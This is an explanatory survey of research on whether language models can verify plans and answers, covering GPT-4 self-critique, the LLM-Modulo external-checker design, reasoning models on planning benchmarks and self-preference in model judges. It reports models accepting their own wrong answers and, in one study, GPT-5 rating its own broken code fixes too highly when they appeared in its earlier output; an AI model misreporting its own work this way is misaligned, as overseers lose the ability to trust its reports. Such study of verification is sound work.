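GPT-4 judged 500 candidate graph colourings with 72.4% accuracy. Only 118 of them were correct, so a program that always answered "incorrect" would have scored 76.4%. GPT-4 accepted 5 of the 118 correct colourings and 25 of the 382 incorrect ones. Only 17% of the colourings it accepted were correct, compared with 24% of the whole set, so the verifier gain was negative. On Mystery Blocksworld, GPT-4 judged just one more plan out of 500 correctly than the always-reject program.

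The Game of 24 figures look much better, yet the loop still failed there. One reason may be that GPT-4 judged only 71% of its own expressions correctly, compared with 79% to 96% for each kind of expression the researchers constructed. An error rate measured on artificial mistakes can therefore understate how often a model misjudges its own work.

Another reason was the prompt, which asked GPT-4 only for the value of the expression and a verdict, leaving almost no room for intermediate steps. Stechly and colleagues also tried telling GPT-4 to think step by step first. In the Game of 24, false acceptances fell to 0.2% and false rejections to 4.3%, and the loop's accuracy rose from 3% to 32%, close to the 38% with the sound verifier. GPT-4 wrote 17 times as many tokens when checking this way. In graph colouring, it still rejected 60% of correct colourings with the step-by-step prompt, and the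 loop solved no problems.

In Blocksworld, GPT-4 made the opposite mistake, accepting incorrect plans. *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023) compared GPT-4's verdicts on the loop's final plans with VAL's. GPT-4 had accepted 54 of the 55 correct plans and 38 of the 45 incorrect ones (84%). The 84% overstates how readily it accepts incorrect plans, because the loop stops when GPT-4 accepts a plan, so most final plans are ones it has accepted. In a separate test by Stechly and colleagues, GPT-4 accepted 17 of its own 45 incorrect plans and rejected 2 of its 55 correct ones.

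A lenient verifier rarely rejects a correct plan, so the Blocksworld loop lost few correct plans and gained whenever GPT-4 caught a bad plan and then wrote a better one. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that some of the gain may have come from having more attempts, but that cannot explain all of it. If the verdicts had been unrelated to correctness, the plan on which the loop stopped would have been right about 40% of the time, like any other, unless later plans were better than first ones. So GPT-4's verdicts, its criticism or both helped in this task.

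### Verdicts mattered more than criticism

Fifteen fresh samples, with no memory of earlier attempts, scored within eight points of yes-or-no feedback on every task, sometimes higher and sometimes lower. This counts against the idea that self-critique works because the solver learns what was wrong with its last attempt. Fresh sampling also takes less computation, since the prompt does not grow with each round.

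The extra samples helped only because a sound verifier chose among them. When Stechly and colleagues took the most common of 15 answers instead, accuracy was 6%, 14%, 42% and 4% on the four tasks, almost the same as with a single answer.

The 2023 graph colouring runs separate the effect of GPT-4's verdicts from the effect of its criticism even more clearly. Stechly and colleagues rescored the self-critique runs as if a sound verifier had stopped each one at the first correct colouring. GPT-4 still wrote all the criticism, and much of it was false. Accuracy was 40%, about the same as with accurate criticism, compared with 1% when GPT-4 decided when to stop.

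In Blocksworld, naming the first error raised GPT-4's accuracy from 60% to 87%, compared with 72% from 25 fresh samples. Stechly and colleagues pass over this exception in their results when they report very little difference between kinds of feedback. In a smaller trial of 50 problems, Valmeekam and colleagues found a gap in the same direction, 74% against 86%. So GPT-4 could use accurate criticism of a plan, but it could not produce such criticism itself. Of 40 of its own plans that contained an impossible move, it recognised 25 as invalid, but it never correctly identified both the first impossible move and the condition that move violated.

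Fresh sampling is also a useful baseline for more elaborate methods. *Tree of Thoughts*, by Yao and colleagues, reported that GPT-4 solved 74% of the same Game of 24 puzzles when it built solutions in stages and rated the partial results. For about the same money, Stechly and colleagues could sample 150 direct answers to each puzzle and use the sound verifier to choose among them, and this solved 70%.

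### How LLM-Modulo works

The Arizona State group concluded that a language model should propose answers and an external checker should decide whether to accept them. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) sets out a general design for this.

A problem from the self-critique runs shows the difference it makes. The orange block starts on the yellow one, which is on the red one, and the blue block is alone on the table. The goal is to have red on orange, blue on red and yellow on blue. On its third attempt, GPT-4 proposed the plan in the middle column.

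| Moves | GPT-4's plan | A correct plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Put orange on the table, then yellow | Put orange on the table, then yellow |
| 5–6 | Put blue on red | Put red on orange |
| 7–8 | Put orange on blue | Put blue on red |
| 9–10 | Put yellow on orange | Put yellow on blue |
| Final tower, from the bottom | Red, blue, orange, yellow | Orange, red, blue, yellow |

GPT-4, acting as its own verifier, called this plan valid, and the loop ended with a wrong answer. In LLM-Modulo, the same plan would go through these steps:

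1. The language model receives the problem and proposes the plan.
2. A reformulator, which can be the same model, translates the plan into the format that each critic needs. For VAL, that is PDDL.
3. A bank of critics examines the plan. Hard critics check correctness, and soft critics check matters such as style or the user's preferences. Blocksworld needs only one hard critic, VAL. Before the first move, VAL confirms that the hand is empty, that orange is on yellow and that nothing is on orange. It then updates its list of facts: the hand holds orange, and yellow is clear. All ten moves pass this test. At the end, blue is on red as required, but red is not on orange and yellow is not on blue, so VAL rejects the plan.
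4. A controller combines the critics' objections into a new prompt. It can say only that the plan failed, or it can list the two unmet goals.
5. The model proposes another plan. If this is the one in the right-hand column, every move passes and all three goals hold. The system returns a plan only when every hard critic has accepted it. Otherwise the loop continues until it reaches its limit and ends without an answer.

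A system that guarantees correct plans can use language models as soft critics, which judge style, but not as hard critics, which check correctness. A soft critic's mistake does not make a plan incorrect.

### What the guarantee covers and what it costs

Every plan that LLM-Modulo returns is correct according to its hard critics, however poor the model that proposed it, but the system may not find a plan. Valmeekam and colleagues gave GPT-4 feedback from VAL on problems it had failed at first, 50 from each of three tasks. Within 15 rounds it solved 41 in Blocksworld, 35 in Logistics (moving packages between cities by truck and plane) and 5 in Mystery Blocksworld. Combined with GPT-4's first-try score of 34%, the Blocksworld result implies about 88% overall, which is what Valmeekam and colleagues measured on 100 problems. In Mystery Blocksworld, the system usually returned no plan, but the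 few it returned were correct.

The main drawback is that someone has to write the formal model, a description of every action with its preconditions and effects. As with the Countdown program, the guarantee covers only the rules in that description. Kambhampati and colleagues propose that a language model draft the description and a human expert correct it, once for each kind of task. This saves labour, but the soundness of the whole system then depends on the expert's review.

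Where a complete formal model exists, an ordinary planning program can often solve the problem, and Kambhampati and colleagues acknowledge that this can be orders of magnitude more efficient than LLM-Modulo. They see more value in LLM-Modulo for problems that people can state only loosely, with a mixture of constraints that no single planner handles. Their example is a set of travel-planning requests, on which the best prompting method for GPT-3.5 Turbo succeeded 0.7% of the time. Adding critics to check the budget and other constraints improved on such baselines about sixfold within ten rounds, but most requests still had no acceptable plan.

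Many tasks, such as writing a persuasive essay, have no hard critic. Kambhampati observes that this makes it easier to overrate a model as a critic, since nobody can show that its criticism is wrong. For some practical planning, such as NASA missions, the Arizona State group envisions a panel of human and automated critics, each of which can report only that it has no objection. This may be sensible, but it gives much weaker assurance than VAL does.

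### How far the conclusions depend on GPT-4

The planning and puzzle experiments tested self-critique in one model, with a few prompts, on small artificial problems. Stechly and colleagues argue that any harder reasoning task would include problems like these, and they used artificial ones because they needed exact answers. But checking a colouring means looking up about two dozen connections in a list without error, and a model that does this badly could still notice a flawed assumption in a paragraph of argument.

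The strongest evidence against generalising from GPT-4 comes from *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, 2025). The paper tested models from 2024 that were not trained as reasoning models, mainly Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and had each one judge its own plans without an external verifier. Self-critique raised Gemini's accuracy in Blocksworld from 49.8% to 85.5%, and to 89.3% with a majority vote over five critiques. When a perfect verifier replaced self-critique, accuracy reached 91.5%. In a version of Mystery Blocksworld, self-critique raised accuracy from 22.3% to 37.8%, level with the perfect verifier. GPT-4o improved from 42.8% to 64.2% in Blocksworld, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 68.0% to 89.5%.

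Much of the improvement came from the critique prompt, which gave the formal rules and instructed the model to look up each action's preconditions, check them and write out the resulting state before moving to the next action. With this prompt, Gemini's accuracy on problems with three to seven blocks rose from about 56% to 79.5%. Leaving out the rules reduced the final figure to 74.4%, and leaving out the three-step procedure as well reduced it to 64.0%. With a prompt that contained only a general instruction to verify step by step, accuracy ended at 57.5%, hardly better than the first answers, so a researcher who had tried only that prompt would have concluded that Gemini could not check its own plans.

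These results refute the general claim that language models of that period could not improve their plans by self-critique. They are weaker evidence against the need for external checkers, because the successful prompt supplied a formal model and a checking procedure, and anyone who has a formal model can run VAL. Bohnet and colleagues also found that false acceptances remained the most common error. On the three-to-seven-block problems, Gemini's 79.5% was well short of the 92.7% achieved with a perfect verifier.

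GPT-4's error rates are specific to that model and the prompts used to test it. The same is true of the finding that self-critique made its answers worse, and may be true of the finding that most feedback made little difference to them. None of these results should be assumed to hold for a later model without a new test.

Other conclusions hold for any model. A loop that stops when its answer matches an answer key does not demonstrate self-correction, and a fair test compares a revision loop with independent samples that use the same amount of compute. Even with better models, evaluations still need to report both error rates, and a guarantee still requires a sound verifier.

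Kambhampati and colleagues at Arizona State also accepted that training could in principle teach a model to verify plans, though with no guarantee. They saw no reason to expect relevant criticism from a model unless its training included "corrections data" as well as correct answers. RLVR reinforces reasoning traces in which a model abandons a wrong approach and reaches a right answer, so it provides something close to the training they described as missing.

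## Reasoning models on planning tasks

Reasoning models produce far better plans than GPT-4 did. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) wrote 360 new problems, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. They later revised the paper to include newer models. Each model received the problem in PDDL, along with worked examples from two other domains, and had one attempt without tools. The validator VAL checked every plan. For comparison, three classical planners had 30 minutes per problem. In a second round, the researchers replaced every name in the problems with a random string, which makes no difference to a classical planner.

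| System | Solved, original names | Solved, scrambled names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (best classical planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

These problems are also much larger than the ones GPT-4 failed, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld instead of five. Gemini 3.1 Pro led narrowly overall, but the results varied widely by domain. It solved all 45 problems about collecting spanners and tightening nuts, compared with 30 for Scorpion Maidu, but only 16 of the problems about coordinating planetary rovers, compared with 31 for Scorpion Maidu.

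Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning traces show that it often recognised a scrambled domain from its structure. For example, it identified Sokoban from the pushing of boxes around a grid. It consistently recognised four of the domains and never recognised the other four. Recognition might let a model reuse a method from its training data, but it probably doesn't explain why Gemini's score fell so little, because scrambling the names reduced the number of solved problems by seven both in the domains it recognised (from 104 to 97) and in those it did not (from 141 to 134).

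Several of the valid plans had more than 200 steps, and GPT-5 found one with 1,729. A single impossible move makes a plan invalid. If each step had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, a plan that long would be valid about once in 35 million attempts. The models must therefore make very few errors on such problems or correct them before answering, and it isn't possible to tell which from the finished plan.

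DeepSeek-R1 needs far more computing resources than classical planning programs. It requires more than 1,000 GiB of GPU memory to run, while the planning programs typically needed seconds on one processor core.

### Producing valid plans and knowing which are valid

Unlike a classical planner, which returns a plan only when its search has reached the goal, a language model can return an invalid plan that looks like any other. Corrêa and colleagues discarded every plan that failed VAL, so their scores measure how often the models produced valid plans, not whether the models could tell which of their plans were valid.

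Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of the problems with original names and failed on 115. If it gave an invalid plan for each failure, only 68% of its plans were valid. If it gave up or ran out of tokens each time, all of its plans were valid and a user could have relied on them without VAL. Corrêa and colleagues do not report how many failures were of each kind, and their prompt asked for a plan without offering a way to decline. On scrambled problems, Gemini's reasoning sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens, so running out of tokens may explain some failures.

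Goebel and Zips (2025), in *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?*, recorded how an earlier group of models failed on 93 competition problems. Claude Sonnet 3.7 Thinking and OpenAI's o1 did best, each solving 63.4%. Most failures were invalid plans. In some cases o1 concluded that no solution existed, although a classical planner solved all but two of the problems, and two Gemini models sometimes ran out of output tokens. The required format made the models include a statement with every action confirming that it was correct, but only 51% of Claude Sonnet 3.7 Thinking's planned actions and 73% of o1's could be executed.

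Problems with no solution are a more direct test, because any full plan for them is wrong. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) made 100 small Blocksworld problems impossible by adding a condition to the goal, and gave them to o1-preview, OpenAI's first public reasoning model. They repeated the test with random strings in place of the names.

| o1-preview's response | Ordinary names | Random names |
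|---|---|---|
| Said the problem was unsolvable | 27% | 16% |
| Returned an empty plan without explanation | 19% | 5% |
| Returned a full plan | 54% | 79% |
| Said a *solvable* problem was unsolvable | 0% | 11.5% |

Rejecting a particular bad plan is not hard, even though showing that no plan exists can be. In more than half of these cases, o1-preview either did not check its plan or checked it badly.

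Models without reasoning training do worse still. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) evaluated four of them, including GPT-4o, with various prompts and agent designs. The models recognised an unsolvable task in 8.9% of 360 attempts. They wrongly called a solvable task unsolvable only once in 1,440 attempts. The tasks differ from those given to o1-preview, so the two detection rates are only roughly comparable.

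### o1 paired with an external verifier

o1-preview also did worse as plans got longer. It solved 97.8% of 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, but only 23.6% of 110 problems that needed at least 20 moves. Valmeekam and colleagues then ran the model in an LLM-Modulo loop with a sound verifier for up to ten rounds.

| Task | o1-preview alone | With verifier | Cost alone | Cost with verifier |
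|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 20 or more moves | 23.6% | 98.2% | $52 | $139 |
| Sokoban | 12.7% | 43.6% | $43 | $203 |
| Graph colouring, 20 points | 64% | 94% | $27 | $56 |
| Travel planning | 10% | 65% | $68 | $432 |
| Trip planning, ten cities | 4% | 15.5% | $131 | $535 |

Working alone, o1-preview failed on 84 of the 110 long Blocksworld problems, but with the verifier it eventually solved all but two. It could find valid plans for nearly all of them within a few tries, but on its own it usually returned invalid ones. If it could have judged its plans as well as the verifier did, it could in principle have run much the same loop of proposing and checking plans inside its own reasoning.

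Part of the improvement came from having more attempts. Valmeekam and colleagues did not test how o1 would do with the same number of fresh attempts and the verifier picking out a valid one. As a rough estimate, with an average success rate of 23.6%, seven or eight independent attempts per problem would solve at most about 88% of the problems, and fewer if some are harder than others. The loop reached 98.2%, so the feedback probably helped too.

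The paper compares the two approaches at similar cost on one task, calendar scheduling. o1-mini solved 94% of the problems for $2.70. GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model without reasoning training, solved 97% for $2.48 when it could try up to 50 times with a verifier. In this test, paying for reasoning brought no advantage when a sound verifier was available.

### Self-critique and its cost

The best results for self-critique in planning still come from models without reasoning training. Bohnet and colleagues found that self-critique improved Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy in other domains as well as Blocksworld. In Logistics, accuracy rose from 60.7% to 93.2%, close to the 95.0% that the same loop reached with a perfect verifier. The gains were smaller on harder problems. In the harder version of Minigrid, where an agent must use keys to get through rooms, self-critique raised accuracy from 39.7% to 43.5%,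 while a perfect verifier raised it to 52.3%.

In one published run of the method on a five-block problem, Gemini rejected three of its own plans in a row, and each time it correctly identified the first impossible move. One of its explanations was partly wrong because it listed two preconditions as unmet when one of them, that the block was on the table, was met. Gemini then accepted a fourth plan, which was valid but ended by lifting a block and putting it back in the same place.

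The experiments don't show whether self-critique beats resampling with the same compute. On Blocksworld problems with three to seven blocks, self-critique gained 23 points with about six model calls per problem, and voting among five critiques reached 84.6% with 14 calls. The critiques are also long because they include the state after every move. Bohnet and colleagues did not try the fair alternative of using the same number of tokens to generate fresh plans and choosing the most common one. This kind of voting barely helped GPT-4 in Blocksworld, so it seems unlikely to have matched a gain of 23 points, but Gemini might respond differently.

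Self-critique was much less useful when Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues applied it to one action at a time. Their agent acted in a simulated world where a single impossible action ended the attempt. A second call to the same model reviewed each action before the agent took it. Impossible actions ended 66% of attempts on solvable tasks, compared with 67% without the reviewer, and token use rose by about 80%. The reviewer saw only the same history as the agent and could not look up the current state. In its successful critiques, Gemini had the formal rules and an instruction to track the state move by move, which probably explains some of the difference.

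None of these studies gave a reasoning model from 2025 or 2026 a mix of valid and invalid plans and measured how often it accepted invalid plans and how often it rejected valid ones. They therefore don't show how well the models that score highly on competition problems can judge plans.

### Has training compiled the verifier into the model?

An external verifier is still central to Kambhampati's explanation for the progress since GPT-4. LLM-Modulo needs the verifier when the system is in use, but RLVR needs it only during training. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe such training as compiling the verifier's signal into the model's parameters.

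A model could learn from that signal to produce plans that tend to pass, or it could learn a procedure for checking any plan, including one that someone else wrote. Kambhampati's account is compatible with either, but only learning the procedure would make the model a verifier.

VAL uses the same procedure in every domain. If a model had learned that procedure in training, it should judge plans well in domains it didn't train on, handle plans longer than any it trained on, and catch its own invalid plans. If it got better at solving problems but not at judging plans, or better at judging plans only in familiar domains, it would have learned something much narrower than VAL's procedure.

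Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, ran part of this test. They measured how well a model solved planning problems, but not how well it judged plans. They trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on 40,000 problems with solutions from ten domains. The model then solved 82.9% of new problems in those domains and none of 500 problems in two other domains. In another version, they shortened the supervised training and then trained the model with GRPO, using VAL to set the reward. The reward was 1 for a valid plan, 0.1 for an executable plan that missed the goal, and −0.1 for a plan with an impossible move. Accuracy levelled off at about 80% in the ten training domains and stayed at zero in the other two.

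The model did not learn VAL's general procedure. This result may not apply to large reasoning models, because the model was very small, started from supervised training on the same ten domains, and wrote plans directly, without a reasoning trace where it could check them. Of the 141 problems Gemini 3.1 Pro solved, it still solved 134 when the domains were scrambled and it did not recognise them, which would be surprising if it had learned only domain-specific patterns.

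Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) present a more optimistic result in *SafeGen-LLM*. They used rewards from formal verification to train models on planning problems with safety rules, such as never stacking anything on a fragile block, and report that the models generalise across domains. By their definition, however, this means solving new problems in each of a set of domains, all of which may have appeared in training. So the result does not contradict the failure that Belcamino and colleagues found. Fan and colleagues also recommend an external assurance system for anyone who needs a guarantee.

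How much a model can learn also depends on how detailed the verifier's feedback is. *Teaching LLMs to Plan* (2025) trained models to reason explicitly about preconditions, effects and changes of state, and gave them feedback on their plans. With detailed feedback, Llama-3's accuracy was 5 points higher in Blocksworld and 15 points higher in Mystery Blocksworld than with only a verdict of valid or invalid. Ordinary RLVR usually provides only the verdict.

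A reader can't confirm that a model has a compiled checker by finding sentences in its trace that look like checks. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes an experiment in which Kambhampati's group replaced a model's correct traces with incorrect or irrelevant ones without reducing its performance on a formal reasoning task. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) concludes that traces can help a model perform well even if they don't mean what they appear to mean.

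A better test would check whether the model keeps valid candidate plans and abandons invalid ones. *SafeInferCom* (2026) does part of this by obtaining intermediate plans from the partly finished reasoning of distilled DeepSeek-R1 models and checking them with VAL. Researchers could use the same method to count how often a model makes the wrong choice.

### Errors as problems grow

Average accuracy can conceal failures on very small problems. Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, proposes measuring the "zero-error horizon", the largest size up to which a model solves every single problem. If *T*<sub>*n*</sub> is the set of all problems up to size *n*, and *C* is the set that the model answers correctly with a fixed prompt, then

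$$\text{ZEH} = \max\{n : T_n \subseteq C\}$$

GPT-5.2 correctly multiplied every pair of numbers up to 126, but answered 10,314 for 127 × 82 instead of 10,414. When deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even number of 1s, it was reliably correct only on strings of up to 4 digits. When deciding whether parentheses balance, it was correct on every string of up to 10 parentheses but failed on one of 11, which cannot balance because 11 is odd.

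These figures come from prompts that required an immediate answer, so they do not measure what GPT-5.2 can do with reasoning. Sato also informally tried the reasoning version, GPT-5.2-Thinking, through its web interface, and it often called an unbalanced string balanced. This shows that reasoning does not remove every such failure, but without an error rate, it does not show how common they are.

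The measure is useful for thinking about verifiers because checking a long plan takes many small operations like these, and one mistake can reverse the verdict. Two models with the same accuracy can have different horizons. Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B both answered 98.6% of multiplications up to 99 × 99 correctly, but their horizons were 33 and 42. But the horizon is sensitive to the prompt. For Qwen2.5-14B, it ranged from 26 to 43 across five wordings of the same question.

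Measuring a horizon requires testing every problem of each size, which soon becomes impossible for planning. Ten blocks can be arranged in about 59 million ways, and each problem combines a starting arrangement with a goal. Researchers have to sample larger problems, and a sample can miss rare failures.

### Plans that must be the shortest

So far, any valid plan has counted as a success. Optimal planning requires the shortest one. VAL confirms that a plan is valid by following its moves, but confirming that it is optimal requires establishing that every shorter sequence of moves fails, and the plan itself contains no evidence of that.

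Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, avoided this difficulty by building Blocksworld problems whose shortest solution follows from a formula. The goal is to stack a set *T* of target blocks, each of which starts in a different tower, with the bottom one already on the table. If depth(*b*) is the number of blocks on top of target *b*, the minimum number of moves is

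$$C_{\text{opt}} = \sum_{b \in T} 2 \cdot \text{depth}(b) + 2(|T| - 1)$$

Each covering block takes two moves, one to lift it and one to put it down. Each target after the first also takes two, one to lift it and one to stack it. With two targets, one under three blocks and the other under one, the minimum is 6 + 2 + 2 = 10 moves.

Gemini 3 Pro found optimal plans for some problems with more than 100 target blocks. LAMA, a classical planner that looks for any valid plan, failed or returned increasingly wasteful plans beyond about 25 target blocks. A second classical planner, which guarantees the shortest plan whenever it finishes, solved none of the problems, but it had only 60 seconds for each.

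The paper describes Gemini's plans as following the optimal length almost perfectly, but overall Gemini solved about 58% of these problems and found optimal solutions to 21%. When each tower held two target blocks, the success rate stayed about the same but the share of optimal solutions fell to 10%. Bohnet and colleagues suggest that Gemini had learned an efficient method for the simpler arrangement and resorted to an inefficient one when the targets got in each other's way.

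As problems grew, Gemini also began to fail on some while still solving larger ones, so a user could not choose a safe maximum size from its successes. VAL could identify the invalid plans, but finding the valid plans that were too long required the formula. For most planning problems no such formula exists, and confirming that a plan is the shortest means searching for a shorter one.

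## Models judging their own answers and other models' answers

The planning tests measured how often models produced valid plans, but not how well reasoning models could tell valid plans from invalid ones. Lu and colleagues used nine other benchmarks to compare how well each of 37 open models judged its own answers, answers from related models and answers from unrelated models. The largest model had 72 billion parameters and none was a leading commercial system, so the results may not hold for the strongest reasoning models.

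### A comparison of 37 models

Lu and colleagues sorted the models into seven families. Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 each have two families, one of base models and one of models with post-training (the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and to reason). The seventh, labelled DeepSeek-R1, consists of four Qwen models that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1's outputs. The study did not include R1 itself.

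Three of the benchmarks were computer-generated puzzles: Sudoku grids with 12 empty cells, multiplication of four-by-four matrices, and 3SAT, in which the solver sets each of a few variables to true or false so that a list of conditions holds. The other six covered school and competition mathematics, science, social science and everyday knowledge. Lu and colleagues prompted the verifier to act as a teacher marking a student's answer, so a model judging its own work was not told that the work was its own. They cut outputs off at 8,192 tokens and dropped any without a final answer. Models that reason at length are most likely to reach such a limit on hard problems, so the study may have left out some of the errors they are most likely to make.

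Verifier gain, the accuracy of accepted answers minus the solver's accuracy, is meant to predict how much resampling would raise accuracy. Lu and colleagues checked this with 12 post-trained models, the three smallest from each of four families, in all 144 pairings of solver and verifier. The largest model had 14 billion parameters. The solver kept answering a question until the verifier accepted an answer, up to ten times. If the verifier rejected all ten, the last one counted. The actual rise in accuracy matched the predicted gain better with ten attempts than with three, as expected, because verifier gain describes the result of unlimited attempts. Each pair's result is an average over the benchmarks, so this is good evidence that verifier gain can rank pairs of models, but weaker evidence that it is accurate for a single task.

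### Better solvers accepted more of their own mistakes

Checking their own answers produced the smallest gains for models. Checking answers from other models in the same family produced somewhat larger gains, and checking answers from other families produced the largest. Larger models rejected fewer correct answers. But models that were better at solving problems accepted a larger share of the wrong answers that they or their family produced, and a slightly smaller share of those from other families.

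Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 both went through GRPO, so comparing the base models with their post-trained versions gives some idea of what reasoning training does. In both generations, the post-trained models accepted more of their own wrong answers, rejected fewer right ones, and gained less from self-verification. Post-trained Qwen3 models also accepted more wrong answers from other models in their family. But post-training made both generations much better at judging answers from other families, and Qwen3 improved the most.

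When the Qwen3 models judged other families' answers, 26 of the 31 or 32 solvers were the same before and after post-training, so the improvement is good evidence that training made the models better verifiers. In self-verification, training changed the answers as well as the judge. A post-trained model could be a better verifier than its base version and still accept more of its own wrong answers, if training had removed the mistakes that were easy to spot and left only the convincing ones.

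### How much the ceiling explains

Part of the pattern in the gains arises because a verifier cannot raise a solver's accuracy above 100%, so stronger solvers have less room to improve. When a strong model judges its own answers, the solver is strong, while its average over other families includes many weak solvers. Even an impartial strong model would therefore seem to do worse when verifying its own answers.

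Post-training raised the accuracy of the Qwen3 solvers by 35.4% on average, which left fewer errors for a verifier to catch. If a verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, keeping only the answers it accepts raises accuracy by 20.0 points for a solver that is 40% accurate, but by 12.1 points for one that is 75% accurate. If the verifier instead accepted 60% of wrong answers, the second gain would fall to 6.8 points. *Mind the Gap* divides each gain by the solver's error rate, which removes much of the effect of having fewer errors to catch, but Lu and colleagues compare undivided gains.

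The ceiling cannot explain why false acceptance rose, because that rate counts only wrong answers. The wrong answers, or how models judge them, must also have changed.

### Familiar reasoning, or checking already done

One explanation is that models favour reasoning that resembles their own. To test this, Lu and colleagues used a separate program to convert each solution into numbers representing its meaning, then measured how similar each solver's solutions were to the verifier's. The verifier accepted more wrong answers when the solutions were more similar, both within and across model families. Across families, verifier gain also fell as similarity increased. A second measure, based on the probability the verifier assigned to the solver's text, showed the same overall pattern.

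A correlation like this could arise without any bias. Two models that solve most problems correctly tend to write similar solutions, and their few errors tend to be hard to spot. Pairs of similar models may therefore have high false acceptance rates only because both models are strong. A better test would compare equally accurate solvers that differ in how closely they resemble the verifier.

The other explanation is that reasoning models have already checked their answers while solving, so a second check adds little. Lu and colleagues propose this because Qwen3 and the DeepSeek models used rechecking phrases in most of their outputs (96% and 73%), while Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 hardly ever did. The two families that used the phrases most also gained least from self-verification.

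The counts are weak evidence for this explanation. The search counted any output that contained at least one of 17 phrases, including "wait", "mistake" and "that's not", so longer outputs were more likely to match, whether or not any check caught an error. With only four families, it is also hard to separate the use of these phrases from the newer models' other differences, including their higher accuracy, which leaves less room for gain.

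Rechecking probably doesn't explain everything, because post-training raised the false acceptance rate and reduced the gain from self-verification in Qwen2.5 too, even though it hardly ever used the rechecking phrases. A more direct test, which Lu and colleagues did not try, would be to stop a reasoning model from rechecking while it solves a problem, then see whether judging its finished answers becomes more useful.

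### Own errors and other models' errors

A model may accept its own wrong answers simply because the questions are hard. If so, it should accept other models' wrong answers to the same questions just as often. To test this, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, had a judge choose between its own wrong answer and another model's better one, then replaced the judge's answer with a third model's wrong answer to the same question. They counted only the difference between the two results as self-preference.

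On a reading-comprehension test, Llama 4 Scout gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 35.3%, only 6.5 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers 33.5%, 7.6 points less than it gave other models' wrong answers. Across 16 models and nine datasets, comparing judges' treatment of their own and other models' wrong answers removed an average of 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured. Most of the judges were older models without reasoning training, and some of the datasets had no objectively right answers.

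*Verification Mirage* used a similar comparison for questions about medical images and found a much larger effect. Six small open models each judged all six models' wrong answers, making 122,364 judgments in total. Each judgment used a fresh prompt that did not say which model had written the answer. Every verifier was more likely to accept its own errors than the other models' errors, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times as high, even after the analysis adjusted for some verifiers being more lenient and some models' errors being more convincing.

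The two studies may disagree partly because models often make the same mistakes. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026; not the Song of *Mind the Gap*) cites an analysis of one leaderboard in which two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If a judge and another model both wrongly chose option C, swapping one answer for the other changes little. Roytburg and colleagues' method would then find no self-preference, even if the judge accepted C only because it had made the same mistake. Open-ended medical questions leave more room for models to make different mistakes.

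Another experiment in *Verification Mirage* supports this explanation. The researchers took 1,503 wrong answers and had the models that wrote them answer the same questions again without seeing their first answers. The new answer was right in 8.3% of cases and repeated the original error in 75.7%. A model that checks an answer by solving the problem again will therefore usually accept such an error, even if it doesn't recognise the answer as its own or prefer its style.

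Shared errors don't fully explain the preference. On a balanced set of right and wrong answers, the models favoured their own right answers over other models' right answers by 5 to 14 percentage points. On average, the preference was 7.1 points stronger for wrong answers, but most of the individual models' differences were too uncertain to interpret. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) offers a possible reason for a general preference. Judges in that study favoured text with low perplexity, meaning text they could easily predict, whoever had written it, and a model's own text usually has low perplexity.

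On tasks with known answers, *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found, like Lu and colleagues, that stronger models made fewer mistakes but were more inclined to favour their own answer when it was wrong. Long reasoning before the verdict reduced this tendency. Roytburg and colleagues found only limited evidence that step-by-step reasoning helped after controlling for question difficulty. However, they used ordinary models told to reason, not models trained to reason at length.

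### Fresh contexts and hidden authorship

Lu and colleagues and *Verification Mirage* both gave the judge a fresh prompt that did not name the answer's author, and models still accepted many of their own mistakes. Models can do worse when they judge within the original conversation. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write fixes for real software problems and rate how likely each fix was to be correct. Test suites determined which fixes worked. The researchers evaluated the ratings using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen working fix gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

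| Who rated GPT-5's fixes | Fresh prompt | Next turn of the conversation | Same response as the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | not given | 0.99 | 0.99 |

GPT-5 rated its broken fixes too highly when they appeared in its own earlier output. Claude Sonnet 4 did not overrate GPT-5's fixes when the researchers presented them as if Claude had written them. A developer who tests a verifier only on another model's code could therefore overestimate how well it judges its own.

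Khullar and colleagues asked models to rate the security of code in a fresh prompt. Telling the models who wrote the code made little difference, typically changing the average rating by less than half a point out of ten.

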